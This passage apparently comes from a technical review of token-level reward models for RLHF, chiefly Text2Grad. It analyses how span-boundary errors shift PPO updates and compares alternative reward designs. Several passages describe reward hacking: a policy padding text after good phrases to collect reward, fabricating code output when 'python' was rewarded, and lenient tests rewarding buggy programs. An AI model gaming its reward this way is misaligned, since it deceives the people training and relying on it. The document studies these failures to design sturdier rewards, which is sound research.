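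If several people have annotated each answer, a majority reference is usually better for token rewards than a union. With a union, one annotator who marks whole paragraphs can determine how much text the reward model is supposed to penalize, even if the other ten marked a single word.

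## What boundary errors do to the training signal

A boundary score counts every wrongly labelled token equally, but the effect of a wrong label on training depends on which label it replaces and where it is in the answer.

### Missed tokens, spill and reversals

If $\delta_t$ is the token reward that the reference spans imply and $\hat\delta_t$ the one that the reward model's spans produce, the *reward error* is $e_t = \hat\delta_t - \delta_t$. In the simple form of the policy gradient, the update from the predicted spans differs from the update from the reference spans by

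$$\hat g - g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A token with the right label adds nothing to this difference. The others fall into three groups.

| Error | Reference reward | Predicted reward | Size of $e_t$ | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missed token | +1 or −1 | 0 | 1 | its term drops out, so the update no longer raises or lowers its probability |
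| spill into neutral text | 0 | +1 or −1 | 1 | the update changes its probability without a reason |
| reversed polarity | +1 or −1 | the opposite | 2 | the update moves its probability the wrong way |

In the wool answer, the reward model penalises four poor tokens and seven neutral ones, and misses six poor ones. The penalties add up to −11, against −10 for the reference, so the total is only 10% off even though 13 of the 40 tokens have the wrong reward. Anyone who compared only the totals per answer would probably be satisfied with the reward model.

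### How an error reaches earlier tokens

PPO replaces the token reward with an *advantage*, which estimates how much better the answer turned out from token $t$ onwards than the training program expected. The expectation comes from a *value function*, a trained predictor of the rewards still to come. In the formula that Wang and colleagues use for Text2Grad,

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\left[r_k + \gamma V_{k+1} - V_k\right].$$

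Here $r_k$ is the token reward plus the penalty for diverging from the starting model, and $V_k$ is the value function's prediction just before token $k$. The settings $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ lie between 0 and 1, and their product determines how quickly later rewards lose influence.

Now compute the advantage once with the reference rewards and once with the predicted ones, holding the value function and the penalty fixed. On subtraction everything cancels except the reward errors:

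$$\Delta A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t} e_k.$$

An error at one token therefore changes the advantage of that token and of every token before it.

Take the scrubbing span on its own. The reference marks tokens 15–20 and the reward model marks 17–24, so $e$ is +1 at tokens 15 and 16 and −1 at tokens 21 to 24. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$, which Wang and colleagues give as a typical value, the error at token 15 is

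$$1 + 0.95 - (0.95^6 + 0.95^7 + 0.95^8 + 0.95^9) \approx -0.8.$$

The table shows what the span's rewards contribute to the advantage at several tokens.

| Token | Reference span | Predicted span | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, "scrub" | −5.3 | −6.1 | −0.8 |
| 16, "it" | −4.5 | −6.4 | −1.9 |
| 17, "hard" | −3.7 | −6.7 | −3.0 |
| 20, "water" | −1.0 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| 21, "for" | 0 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
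| 24, "minutes." | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The reward model missed "scrub", yet training discourages the word slightly more than it should. The largest error is on "for", which there was no reason to penalise.

Errors at the start and end of a span have different effects because a reward affects only the word it is on and the words before it. If the span had started late but ended in the right place, "scrub" would still get −3.3 from the penalties on the words after it, instead of −5.3. If it had started in the right place but ended late, "for" would get the full −3.7, with no later reward to offset it. Ending early can also do harm. If the span had stopped at "with", the words "boiling water", which describe what ruins the sweater, would get 0 instead of penalties of −1.95 and −1.

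Because of this backward flow, a mark just after a fault can still discourage the fault, along with any harmless text in between, but a mark before the fault can't. The reward model missed the bleach advice but penalised "once or twice" shortly afterwards, and part of that penalty reaches the advice. "Pour" gets −2.1 instead of −3.7, and "bleach" gets −2.4 instead of −1.

These figures depend on $\gamma\lambda$. At 0, every error stays on its own token, while at 1, the error at a token is the sum of all reward errors from there to the end. The figures also assume a fixed value function. In real training, the value function learns from the same faulty rewards, so it comes to predict penalties that the reward model gives regularly. If the reward model always penalises whatever follows "boiling water", the value function will lower its prediction once those words appear, and more of the penalty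 will shift to the token choices that led there.

### The factor of 2.8

Wang and colleagues use the same formula to argue for token rewards. Suppose two answers differ in quality at token $k$. With token rewards, that difference enters the advantage at an earlier token $t$ with weight $(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}$. If the whole reward arrives at the last token $T$, the weight is only $(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}$. The first weight is larger by a factor of $(\gamma\lambda)^{-(T-k)}$. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$ and a difference 20 tokens before the end, this factor is $0.95^{-20}$, or about 2.8. Wang and colleagues conclude that their feedback is nearly three times more effective for early credit assignment.

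The ratio is correct if the value function is fixed, but it measures only weight. Effectiveness also depends on whether the rewards are in the right place, and a misplaced reward gets the same boost as a correctly placed one. For the scrubbing span, token rewards produce errors of −0.8 at "scrub" and −3.7 at "for". If the program added up the same marks and gave the total as a single reward at token 40, the reward error would be −2 there, shrinking to about −0.6 at "scrub" and −0.8 at "for". Token rewards therefore make the error at "for" about five times as large.

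The factor is also sensitive to the settings. At $\gamma\lambda = 0.99$ it is 1.2, and at 1 there is no difference in weight at all. (The formula in the paper's main text overstates the gap between the two advantages, because it doesn't subtract the weight that an end-of-answer reward already has.)

### Wide spans carry more weight

Text2Grad gives every token in a span the same reward, so a longer span produces a stronger update. For a span of $n$ tokens, the rewards contribute

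$$\frac{1 - (\gamma\lambda)^n}{1 - \gamma\lambda}$$

to the advantage at its first token, with a plus or minus sign according to polarity. Suppose the only fault in the wool answer were "boiling water". A reward model that marked just those two words would contribute −1.95 at the first of them. One that marked the whole 14-word sentence would contribute −10.2 at its first word. Over all the marked tokens, the contributions add up to −2.95 for the narrow span and −85.3 for the wide one. A reward model that habitually marks too much therefore changes how hard training pushes as well as which words it pushes on.

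Dividing each span's reward by its length would equalise the total reward per span, but it wouldn't put the reward on the right words. The two words at fault would get −0.5 each from the narrow span and only −0.07 each from the wide one.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to weight tokens within a span. One gave full rewards to nouns and verbs and a fifth of that to other words. The other reduced the reward steadily from 1 at the first token to 0.1 at the last. Both produced worse summaries than equal rewards. Neither removes the effect of length. Under the second scheme, for example, the reward averages 0.55 per token, so a longer span still receives a larger total.

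### Whether precision matters more than recall

Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall in a reward model used for training, because a reward with the wrong sign corrupts the gradient, while missing a token "merely reduces update density". The argument is sound for reversals. The span containing the good advice to blot the stain contributed +6.7 at "blot". That contribution would have been 0 if the reward model had missed the span, and −6.7 if it had marked the span as poor.

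Token precision doesn't measure how often the reward has the wrong sign. On UltraFeedback, the reward model's precision for poor tokens was 0.46, so more than half of the tokens it penalised were not marked poor in the reference. Some of these may be neutral and others good. If all of them were neutral, the average reference reward of a penalised token would be −0.46, and the penalties would have the right sign on average. If all of them were good, the average would be +0.08, and the reward model would be penalising text that is, on average, slightly better than neutral.

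Wang and colleagues don't publish a table comparing reference polarity with predicted polarity, so we can't tell from their scores where the model lies between these extremes. Reversals are probably uncommon, because the human reviewers accepted most of the model's outputs and would likely have noticed if praise and criticism were swapped. Some of the unsupported penalties may also fall on real faults that GPT-4o didn't list.

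The argument also slightly understates the harm of missed tokens. Suppose the policy writes a poor phrase half the time and an acceptable one otherwise, and treat each phrase as a single token. The reward model gives −1 to 22% of the poor phrases, matching its recall on UltraFeedback, and 0 to all other phrases. The value function learns the average reward, which is −0.11. The advantage is therefore −0.89 when the reward model catches the poor phrase and +0.11 when it misses it, so training mildly encourages the poor phrase in 78% of the cases where it occurs. Training still discourages the poor phrase on average, but the average advantages of the two phrases differ by only 0.22, compared with 1 if the reward model caught every poor phrase.

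If the reward model also penalises the acceptable phrase some of the time, that rate comes off the gap. What counts on average is

$$J = \text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate},$$

where the false-alarm rate is the share of tokens that aren't poor but get a penalty anyway. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same quantity, known as Youden's index, for right-or-wrong verdicts on whole answers. In their model, wrong answers die out if $J$ is above 0 and take over if it is below 0. Noise that leaves $J$ positive slows learning without changing where it ends.

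For poor tokens, $J$ is positive whenever precision is higher than the share of tokens that are poor. Wang and colleagues estimate that 63–70% of tokens are neutral, so at most 37% can be poor. A precision of 0.46 is higher than that, so $J$ is positive, but the signal is weak. If 15% of tokens are poor, the false-alarm rate is about 5% and $J$ is about 0.17.

Choosing by precision and choosing by $J$ can lead to different reward models. Wang and colleagues also trained a version on labels that GPT-4o wrote without reasoning first. Its precision for poor tokens on UltraFeedback was lower, at 0.40, but its recall was higher, at 0.35. With the same 15% of poor tokens, its $J$ would be about 0.26, which would make it the better choice by $J$, assuming both versions were scored against the same reference. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on faulty automatic rewards, Gupta and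 Joshi (2026) find advice in the literature both to put precision first and to maximise $J$, and they treat the question as open.

A reward model that marks very little may also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives similar rewards to the answers that the policy is likely to write, however accurately it ranks them. The theorem covers one reward per answer, but the same concern applies when a reward model marks so few spans that most answers receive only zeros.

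### When good spans are easier to find

On UltraFeedback, the reward model identified 43% of the good tokens but only 22% of the poor ones. If the reference contains equal numbers of both, the model correctly rewards about two good tokens for each poor one it correctly penalises. The training signal reinforces what the policy already does well more than it corrects the policy's faults.

The imbalance also changes the total reward. If a long answer has 100 good and 100 poor tokens, and its reference rewards add up to 0, a reward model with the published precision of 0.66 for good tokens and 0.46 for poor ones would mark about 65 tokens as good and 48 as poor, for a total of +17.

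This could encourage longer answers. A further paragraph with 20 good and 20 poor tokens should add nothing to the reward, but it would add about 3.5 if these average rates held for every answer. The value function can offset a bonus that every answer gets, but continuing would still bring more reward than stopping. On programs, recall was nearly equal for good tokens (0.68) and poor ones (0.71), so this cause of imbalance hardly exists there.

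### Evidence from other noisy rewards

Most of the theory and experiments on faulty rewards concern one verdict per answer or reasoning step, so they apply to spans only by analogy. They usually find that rewarding wrong work (a false positive) is worse than rejecting correct work (a false negative). In experiments by Rad and colleagues on Python programs, training with accurate rewards reached a score of 20.8. With $J$ held at 0.3, it reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a sharper contrast, also on programs. Problems with tests that rejected correct code made the model level off too early, while tests that accepted incorrect code led to a sudden drop in accuracy partway through training.

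In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) study reward models that score each step of a solution. They prove that false positives limit accuracy when a program samples many answers and keeps one that the reward model accepts. If half of the answers are right and the reward model accepts every right answer and 20% of the wrong ones, accuracy can't rise above 0.5/0.6, or 83%, however many answers the program samples. False negatives only increase the number of samples needed. The proof applies to a fixed policy. In Rad and colleagues' model of training, the policy changes, and accuracy has no such limit as long as $J$ is positive.

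Agrawal and colleagues also ran a small training test. Their method cut the share of wrong steps the reward model accepted from 69% to 47%, but raised the share of right steps it rejected from 4% to 13%. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters trained with the revised reward model scored 42.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 31.2% with the original. Scores improved on three of the six test sets and fell slightly on two. Gupta and Joshi list the same final score, 31.16%, for a training run that began at 71.11%. If it is the same run, the revised reward model mostly reduced how far the score fell during training.

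These results support Wang and colleagues' preference for precision only on good spans. Marking a span good by mistake rewards text that doesn't deserve it, as a false positive does, while marking a span poor by mistake is closer to a false negative because it penalises acceptable text. Missing a poor span is like letting a wrong answer through. By analogy, a reward model needs precision on good spans and recall on poor ones. On UltraFeedback, the lowest score for Text2Grad's reward model was its recall on poor spans. The analogy is loose, since a missed poor token gets 0 and not +1.

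How predictable an error is may matter more than its direction. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models on sums with decimals and corrupted the rewards in controlled ways. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did a rule that rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the model learned to avoid that format. Rewarding every answer that contained a certain word did lasting harm. Accuracy reached 85.6% under correct rewards but stalled at 64.3% when the rewarded word was "Certainly". When it was "python", the model began writing code-like text and making up the output, and accuracy collapsed to 0.6%. The error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes.

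A span that ends a word or two late at random is probably fairly harmless, because the policy can't learn to cause the error. A reward model that regularly extends good marks to the end of the sentence is more dangerous, because the policy could add padding after every good phrase and receive +1 for each extra token. Token precision might be the same in both cases.

Some errors that the policy could exploit may not become a bigger problem as training continues. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested program-checking suites that were too lenient but still had a positive $J$, and found that the share of undeserved rewards didn't grow during training in any of three model families. However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated in tasks that could be identified in advance, which an average over all tasks didn't show.

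A wrong penalty can help training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified policy that training can get stuck on mediocre outputs that the policy already writes often. A reward that is too low for those outputs moves the policy towards better ones. Penalties that extend into bland neutral text might occasionally have the same effect, but the proof concerns whole outputs and nobody seems to have tested the effect on spans.

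Since the policy's answers change during training, a table of token labels from before training may soon be out of date. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. For a span marker, an evaluator could collect reference spans for a sample of answers from late in training and check whether the unsupported good marks have become more frequent, longer, or concentrated on particular phrases.

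## What training experiments show, and designs that need less exact spans

Wang and colleagues trained policies with the Text2Grad reward model on summaries, programs and open-ended questions. On all three, the policy did better than one trained by PPO with a single score per answer. The gains are moderate and fairly consistent, but the experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from marking the right words.

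### Text2Grad against one score per answer

| Test | No reinforcement learning | PPO, one score per answer | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.195 | 0.262 | 0.291 |
| Programs (average pass rate) | 61.1% | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| Open-ended questions (AlpacaEval) | 22.6 | 32.4 | 34.7 |

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. GPT-4o, which supplied the labels, scores only 0.203 on it, so ROUGE-L probably reflects resemblance to the human summaries more than overall quality. A GPT-4 judge also preferred Text2Grad's summaries to PPO's, with a 12% gain in win rate, although GPT-4 is closely related to GPT-4o. The paper reports a ROUGE-L gain over PPO of 6.7 points in its text, but its results show a gain of 2.9.

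The pass rate is the share of programs that pass their tests on the first attempt, averaged over four benchmarks. Most of the gain comes from two of them, MBPP (73.3% against 68.5%) and its stricter version MBPP+ (61.6% against 55.8%). On HumanEval+, the gap is 0.6 points, or one problem out of 164. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer.

Text2Grad also scored higher than PPO with a different policy, Mistral-7B-Instruct. The policy's average pass rate was 45.3% and its AlpacaEval score was 29.4 with Text2Grad, compared with 42.4% and 19.6 with PPO. Each training step took only 9–11% longer than with PPO, and GPT-4o's annotations for all three datasets cost only about $73. The paper gives no margins of error for the final scores, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

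PPO and Text2Grad differ in more than where they place rewards. PPO's reward model was trained on pairs of answers labelled better and worse, and Text2Grad's on critiques from GPT-4o. Text2Grad's reward model also writes a critique before it lists any spans, and it rewards about 30% of the tokens, while PPO's rewards only the last one. Any of these differences could produce a better policy even if the span boundaries were poor.

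### What the ablations change

Wang and colleagues also trained summary policies with parts of the method removed or replaced.

| Reward used in training | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Text2Grad in full | 0.291 |
| human feedback, converted to token rewards | 0.286 |
| GPT-4o labels written without reasoning first | 0.275 |
| one score per answer (PPO) | 0.262 |
| one reward per sentence or clause, for factual correctness | 0.254 |
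| full spans, with the reward shrinking from first to last token | 0.253 |
| full spans, with most of the reward on nouns and verbs | 0.237 |
| labels on about 70% of tokens | 0.196 |

Labelling most of the tokens left ROUGE-L where it was before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o had to label words one by one, and Wang and colleagues report that many of the labels fell on function words. The result is a reason to avoid marking too much, but it doesn't isolate the effect of span boundaries, because the number of rewarded tokens, their positions and the reasons for rewarding them all changed together.

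The two weighting schemes come closer because they keep the spans and change only how the reward is distributed within them. Both did worse than PPO with a single score, so the policy seems quite sensitive to that distribution. But both also reduce the total reward, which could explain the lower scores, and Wang and colleagues don't report a version that restores it.

Training on human feedback worked almost as well as training on GPT-4o's. This hints that training can work despite a lot of disagreement about boundaries, since other annotation studies suggest that people and GPT-4o may have marked quite different words. There is no overlap score between the two sets of marks to confirm that they did.

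The version without reasoning is more informative because it has both a published localisation score and a trained policy on every dataset. The next table gives token F1, calculated from the published precision and recall. Each cell shows the score for labels written with reasoning, then the score for labels written without it.

| Dataset | F1, good tokens | F1, poor tokens | Policy result |
|---|---|---|---|
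| Summaries | 0.60 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.46 | 0.291 / 0.275 |
| Programs | 0.66 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 66.1% / 59.2% |
| Open-ended questions | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.37 | 34.7 / 28.6 |

Overlap with the reference spans was a poor guide to which reward model would train the better policy. On open-ended questions, the reward model with the higher F1 on both good and poor spans trained a policy that scored 6.1 points lower on AlpacaEval. On programs, the F1 scores were close, but the pass rates differed by almost seven points, and the policy trained by the version without reasoning fell below the untrained model's 61.1%.

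This may be because the references changed too. If each reward model was scored against its own kind of labels, a high F1 shows only that the model imitated those labels well. Labels written without reasoning could be easier to imitate and still mark less useful passages. When GPT-4o compared the two reward models' spans, it preferred the version with reasoning on all three datasets, by 53% to 38% on open-ended questions. The version it preferred also produced the better policy each time.

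### An experiment that would isolate the boundaries

None of the Text2Grad experiments moves the boundaries by a known amount and keeps everything else fixed. Such an experiment would be fairly simple:

1. Have an annotator mark each new answer that the policy writes, as usual.
2. Before assigning rewards, have a program move every span by $k$ tokens, without changing its length or polarity.
3. Train one policy for each value of $k$, with the same prompts, settings and number of steps, and repeat each run with several random seeds.
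4. Compare the policies' final scores.

The number of marked tokens and their total reward stay the same, unless a span runs off the end of the answer or into another span. Spans on summaries average 7 to 9 tokens, so the shifts would affect overlap roughly as follows.

| Shift of an eight-token span | Token F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 2 tokens | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 tokens | 0.50 | 0.33 |
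| 8 tokens | 0 | 0 |

If the policies were equally good up to a shift of two tokens and much worse at eight, a developer could ignore small boundary errors. If performance hardly fell at any shift, the benefit of Text2Grad would have to come from something other than exact placement.

Early and late shifts need separate runs because a penalty affects earlier tokens but not later ones. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$, an eight-token poor span contributes −6.7 at the fault's first token when correctly placed, −6.1 when placed two tokens late, and −5.3 when placed two tokens early. The early span also contributes nothing at the fault's last two tokens.

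Two further runs would make the results easier to interpret. In one, the program would put each answer's total reward on the last token, which would show whether placement matters at all. In the other, it would place the spans at random.

A reward model's own mistakes would complicate the experiment, so GPT-4o should mark the answers during training. Four passes over 5,000 posts would produce 20,000 answers, and marking them would cost about $32 per run at the $0.0016 per summary that Wang and colleagues paid.

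### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The finding of Razin and colleagues that similar rewards slow training means that the most accurate reward model need not train the best policy. They define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, and measure how far apart the rewards are by the *reward variance*:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right].$$

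Suppose the policy usually writes one of three answers to a prompt. A reward model that gives them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 may rank them perfectly, but the rewards differ so little that they give PPO only a weak signal. Another that gives 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 ranks the last two in the wrong order but still pushes the policy strongly towards the best answer. The researchers prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so this lower bound doubles if the variance falls to an eighth.

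Researchers tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback. A strong public reward model served as the true reward. They compressed its scores without changing the ranking to create a reward model with perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances from 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked 59–66% of the policy's own answers correctly. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the ordinary models even raised the true reward more than training with the true reward itself.

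After one pass, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on answers from UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to make the point. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, because policies trained with less accurate rewards levelled off sooner and could start to get worse.

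When spans are marked, an answer's total reward is the sum of its token rewards. If a reward model always marks one good and one poor span of equal length, every answer's total is 0, so the totals have no variance, however exact the boundaries are. But the theory applies only partly here, because Text2Grad computes an advantage for each token, so the policy could still learn from such marks.

The theory also assumes exact gradients, which would require averaging over every answer the policy might write. Real training estimates the gradient from a few samples, and a main argument for well-placed rewards is that they make this estimate less noisy. The results of Razin and colleagues therefore can't show how much a boundary error matters. They are still a reason for an evaluator to sample several answers to each prompt and check that the answers get different rewards.

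In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models, and no single reward model was best for all of them. An evaluator should therefore measure localisation on answers from the language model that the developer plans to train.

### Rewards on whole sentences

A developer can avoid the boundary problem by using a separate program to set the boundaries. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits each answer into sentences with a small trained segmenter and gives every sentence a reward. The reward model learns from ordinary pairs of better and worse answers, so nobody has to mark spans.

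The reward model gives a running score to the text so far, and a sentence's reward is the change that the sentence causes. If $c_i$ is the $i$-th sentence, then

$$\hat r(c_i) = r(x, c_1, \ldots, c_i) - r(x, c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1}).$$

In the wool answer, the running score might rise from 0 to 0.6 after the advice to blot the stain, then fall to −0.4 after the advice to scrub it with boiling water. The second sentence would then have a reward of −1.0. The score for the whole answer is a weighted sum of the sentence rewards, and the model learns the weights. The researchers train the model to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. With equal weights, the intermediate scores would cancel out, leaving only the score of the complete answer, as in a conventional reward model.

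In reinforcement learning, each sentence's weighted reward goes on that sentence's last token. A judge model chose the resulting policy's answers 58.5% of the time over those of a policy trained with one reward per answer. Correcting for the judge's bias toward longer answers lowered the figure to 51.4%, which is hard to distinguish from a tie with 805 prompts. The reward model was 2.7% more accurate on a standard benchmark than one that scores whole answers.

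Other results for sentence rewards are mixed. In the Text2Grad ablations, rewards on sentences or clauses did slightly worse than PPO on summaries and on programs (60.3% against 62.5%). Those rewards measured only whether each piece was correct, so a summary could earn them with true but unimportant sentences. Most of the added training time comes from the segmenter. Qiu and colleagues found that a larger one increased training time by 19.7% with almost no gain.

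### Segments cut where the model is unsure

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, divide text into segments shorter than sentences, starting a new one where a language model is uncertain about the next word. After "scrub it hard with boiling", the next word is almost certainly "water", so "boiling" and "water" stay in the same segment. After "Then", many words are possible, so a new segment can begin.

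Their measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token,

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. A token starts a new segment if the entropy at its position is above 1.75. With natural logarithms, that is roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among six tokens. The model that makes the cuts is the policy's starting version. PPO already runs this model to compute the penalty for straying from it, so the cuts should add little cost.

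The reward model scores each segment, and the answer's score is the average of its segment scores. As with the sentence method, preference pairs are the only training data. Before training the policy, Yin and colleagues adjust each segment's reward for its position, since typical rewards differ between the beginning and the end of an answer. They then divide the adjusted reward equally among the segment's tokens. The next table gives results for a policy with 3.8 billion parameters. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult requests. A judge model again scores the answers, here without a correction for length.

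| Reward | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average characters per AlpacaEval answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| one per answer | 27.1 | 31.3 | 2,164 |
| one per sentence | 25.6 | 32.8 | 2,626 |
| one per token | 27.8 | 27.2 | 1,940 |
| one per segment, divided among its tokens | 31.1 | 34.0 | 2,257 |
| one per segment, repeated on every token | 26.3 | 23.0 | 1,795 |
| one per segment, with 0 on the other tokens | 26.0 | 39.1 | 2,666 |
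| segment rewards combined into one per answer | 27.2 | 30.9 | 2,079 |

The last row is the kind of control that the Text2Grad experiments lack. It uses the same reward model as the fourth row but gives the judgments as one number, and most of the gain disappears. Qiu and colleagues ran a similar comparison, in which their policy won 55.8% of the time against one trained on the combined rewards. Both results suggest that local rewards help because they are local, not only because the reward model is better.

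The fifth row matters for Text2Grad, which also repeats a span's reward on every token. Yin and colleagues believe that repeating the reward amplified some very negative rewards and taught their policy to write answers that were too short. Text2Grad's token rewards stay between −1 and +1, so the effect may be milder there, but a long poor span still gets a large total penalty. Wang and colleagues didn't test dividing the reward by the span's length.

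Training seems to tolerate a range of segment lengths. Thresholds from 1.75 to 2.25, which gave average segments of about 10 to 22 tokens, all worked much better than 1.5, which cut the text more finely. The segments had to be reasonably complete units, but their exact boundaries apparently mattered less. (The reward model was different for each threshold, so this isn't a clean test of boundary errors either.)

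A developer can't get the same benefit by applying an ordinary reward model to unfinished answers. When Yin and colleagues tried this with segments, the length-controlled score fell to 14.4, below the untrained policy's 18.9. Qiu and colleagues' sentence-based policy beat a similar shortcut 76.5% of the time. Reward models that have only seen complete answers seem to judge partial ones badly.

### Rewriting the disliked passages

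CH-Wang and colleagues use human span marks without turning them into token rewards. They give a language model the answer, along with one annotator's marks and reasons, and have it rewrite the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right. An answer with five disliked spans becomes a chain of six versions, and each step gives a pair in which the later version should be better.

The rewriter may edit words outside the marked span. If an annotator highlights only "boiling" and gives factual error as the reason, the rewriter can replace the whole instruction to scrub with hot water. The mark therefore doesn't have to cover exactly the right words, as long as it directs the rewriter to the right problem.

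Training then uses the difference between the two versions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for this kind of data, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$, a better answer $y^+$ and a worse answer $y^-$, it increases

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)},$$

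where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. Each logarithm is a sum over tokens. Tokens before the first edit have the same context in both versions, so their terms cancel. The edit thus determines where the training signal begins, wherever the annotator's highlight started.

Four people compared answers from the trained models on 40 new prompts. The results are Elo ratings, where a larger gap between two models means people are more likely to prefer the higher-rated model's answer.

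| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | – | 1383 |
| two independent answers, ranked by people | 277 | 1465 |
| original answer and first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| original answer and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| steps in the chain, sampled | 277 | 1620 |
| all steps in the chain | 1,303 | 1634 |

Training on all the steps scored 169 points higher than training on ordinary preference pairs, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from 4 to 247 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is very uncertain. An automatic judge found a gap of 253 points, with a narrower interval. The number of pairs explains little of the gain, since training on a sample of the steps, with the same number of pairs as the ordinary method, did almost as well as training on all of them.

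The methods also differ in that CH-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to imitate the final rewrites before training it on any of the rewrite pairs. The model trained on ordinary pairs didn't have this step. Imitation alone brought no improvement, with an Elo of 1377, but it could still have prepared the model for training on the rewrite pairs.

The Text2Grad experiments include a related method, imitation learning from language feedback, which trains a model on improved answers without contrasting them with the worse ones. It performed about as well as PPO on summaries and programs, and below Text2Grad on all three tasks. Together, the two studies suggest that most of the benefit comes from the contrast between the two versions. They don't establish whether rewriting is better than token rewards, because neither study used the same marks for both.

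Rewriting has drawbacks. It requires a model that can fix the faults in each annotated answer, and a check that each step changes only one passage. The two answers in each resulting pair are also unusually similar, and DPO sometimes failed catastrophically on these pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues tried four training losses and chose APO-down over DPO for the rewrites. The pairs also come from a fixed set of old answers, whereas Text2Grad's reward model can mark each new answer that the policy writes.

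### Training the span marker on overlap

If a developer does need token rewards on freely chosen spans, the remaining option is to improve the reward model's localisation. Once a reward model like Text2Grad's has learned to copy annotations, the developer could train it further with reinforcement learning. The reward model, acting as the policy, would write an annotation, a program would compare its spans with those in the reference annotation, and the F1 score would be the reward.

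This reward encourages silence, because an empty prediction earns a full 1 on a clean answer, while even a good prediction on a faulty one usually earns less. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer has no poor spans, and $F$ the average F1 that the reward model gets on answers that do. Marking nothing earns $p$ on average, while marking its best guess earns $(1-p)F$. Marking pays only if

$$F > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

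If $F$ is 0.30, about the reward model's token F1 for poor text on UltraFeedback, the model should mark a fault only when $p$ is below 0.23, that is, when a fault is at least 77% likely. Training on F1 could therefore lower its already low recall on poor spans. Halving the reward for a correct empty prediction would raise the threshold for $p$ to 0.375, but would also cause more false alarms on clean answers.

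Token F1 also favours wide spans when the reward model is unsure. Suppose a fault lies in one of two neighbouring phrases of four tokens each, with equal probability. Marking one gives an expected F1 of 0.5, while marking both always gives 8/12, or 0.67. The wider mark scores higher, but it always penalises four tokens that aren't at fault. A developer who trains on F1 should watch the average span length and also measure exact or near-exact matches.

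### Choosing among sampled annotations

A reward model can also produce better spans without further training if it annotates the same answer several times and a program keeps the most typical annotation, as Lyu and colleagues did for translation errors. For annotations $z_1, \ldots, z_N$ and a similarity score $u$, this method, *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, chooses

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z_i} \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} u(z_i, z_j).$$

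Suppose a reward model annotates the poor text in the wool answer four times, and $u$ is token F1.

| Annotation | Tokens marked poor | Average F1 with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17–24 and 36–38 | 0.42 |
| B | 15–20 | 0.60 |
| C | 15–20 and 30–33 | 0.67 |
| D | 17–20 and 30–33 | 0.63 |

The method picks C, which matches the reference exactly, although the method never sees the reference. It works here because the mistakes in A, B and D differ, while the correct parts recur. If most of the samples had missed the bleach advice, the method would probably have picked an annotation that missed it too.

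The method is most useful when the reward model gives a high probability to a fault but splits it among several possible boundaries. Suppose it gives a probability of 20% to an empty list and 10% to each of eight lists that mark the bleach advice with slightly different boundaries. The empty list is the single most likely output, even though the total probability of a fault is 80%. Minimum Bayes risk decoding would choose one of the eight lists if they overlap reasonably well. When some annotations are empty, the SoftF1 of Lyu and colleagues is a better choice of $u$ than F1.

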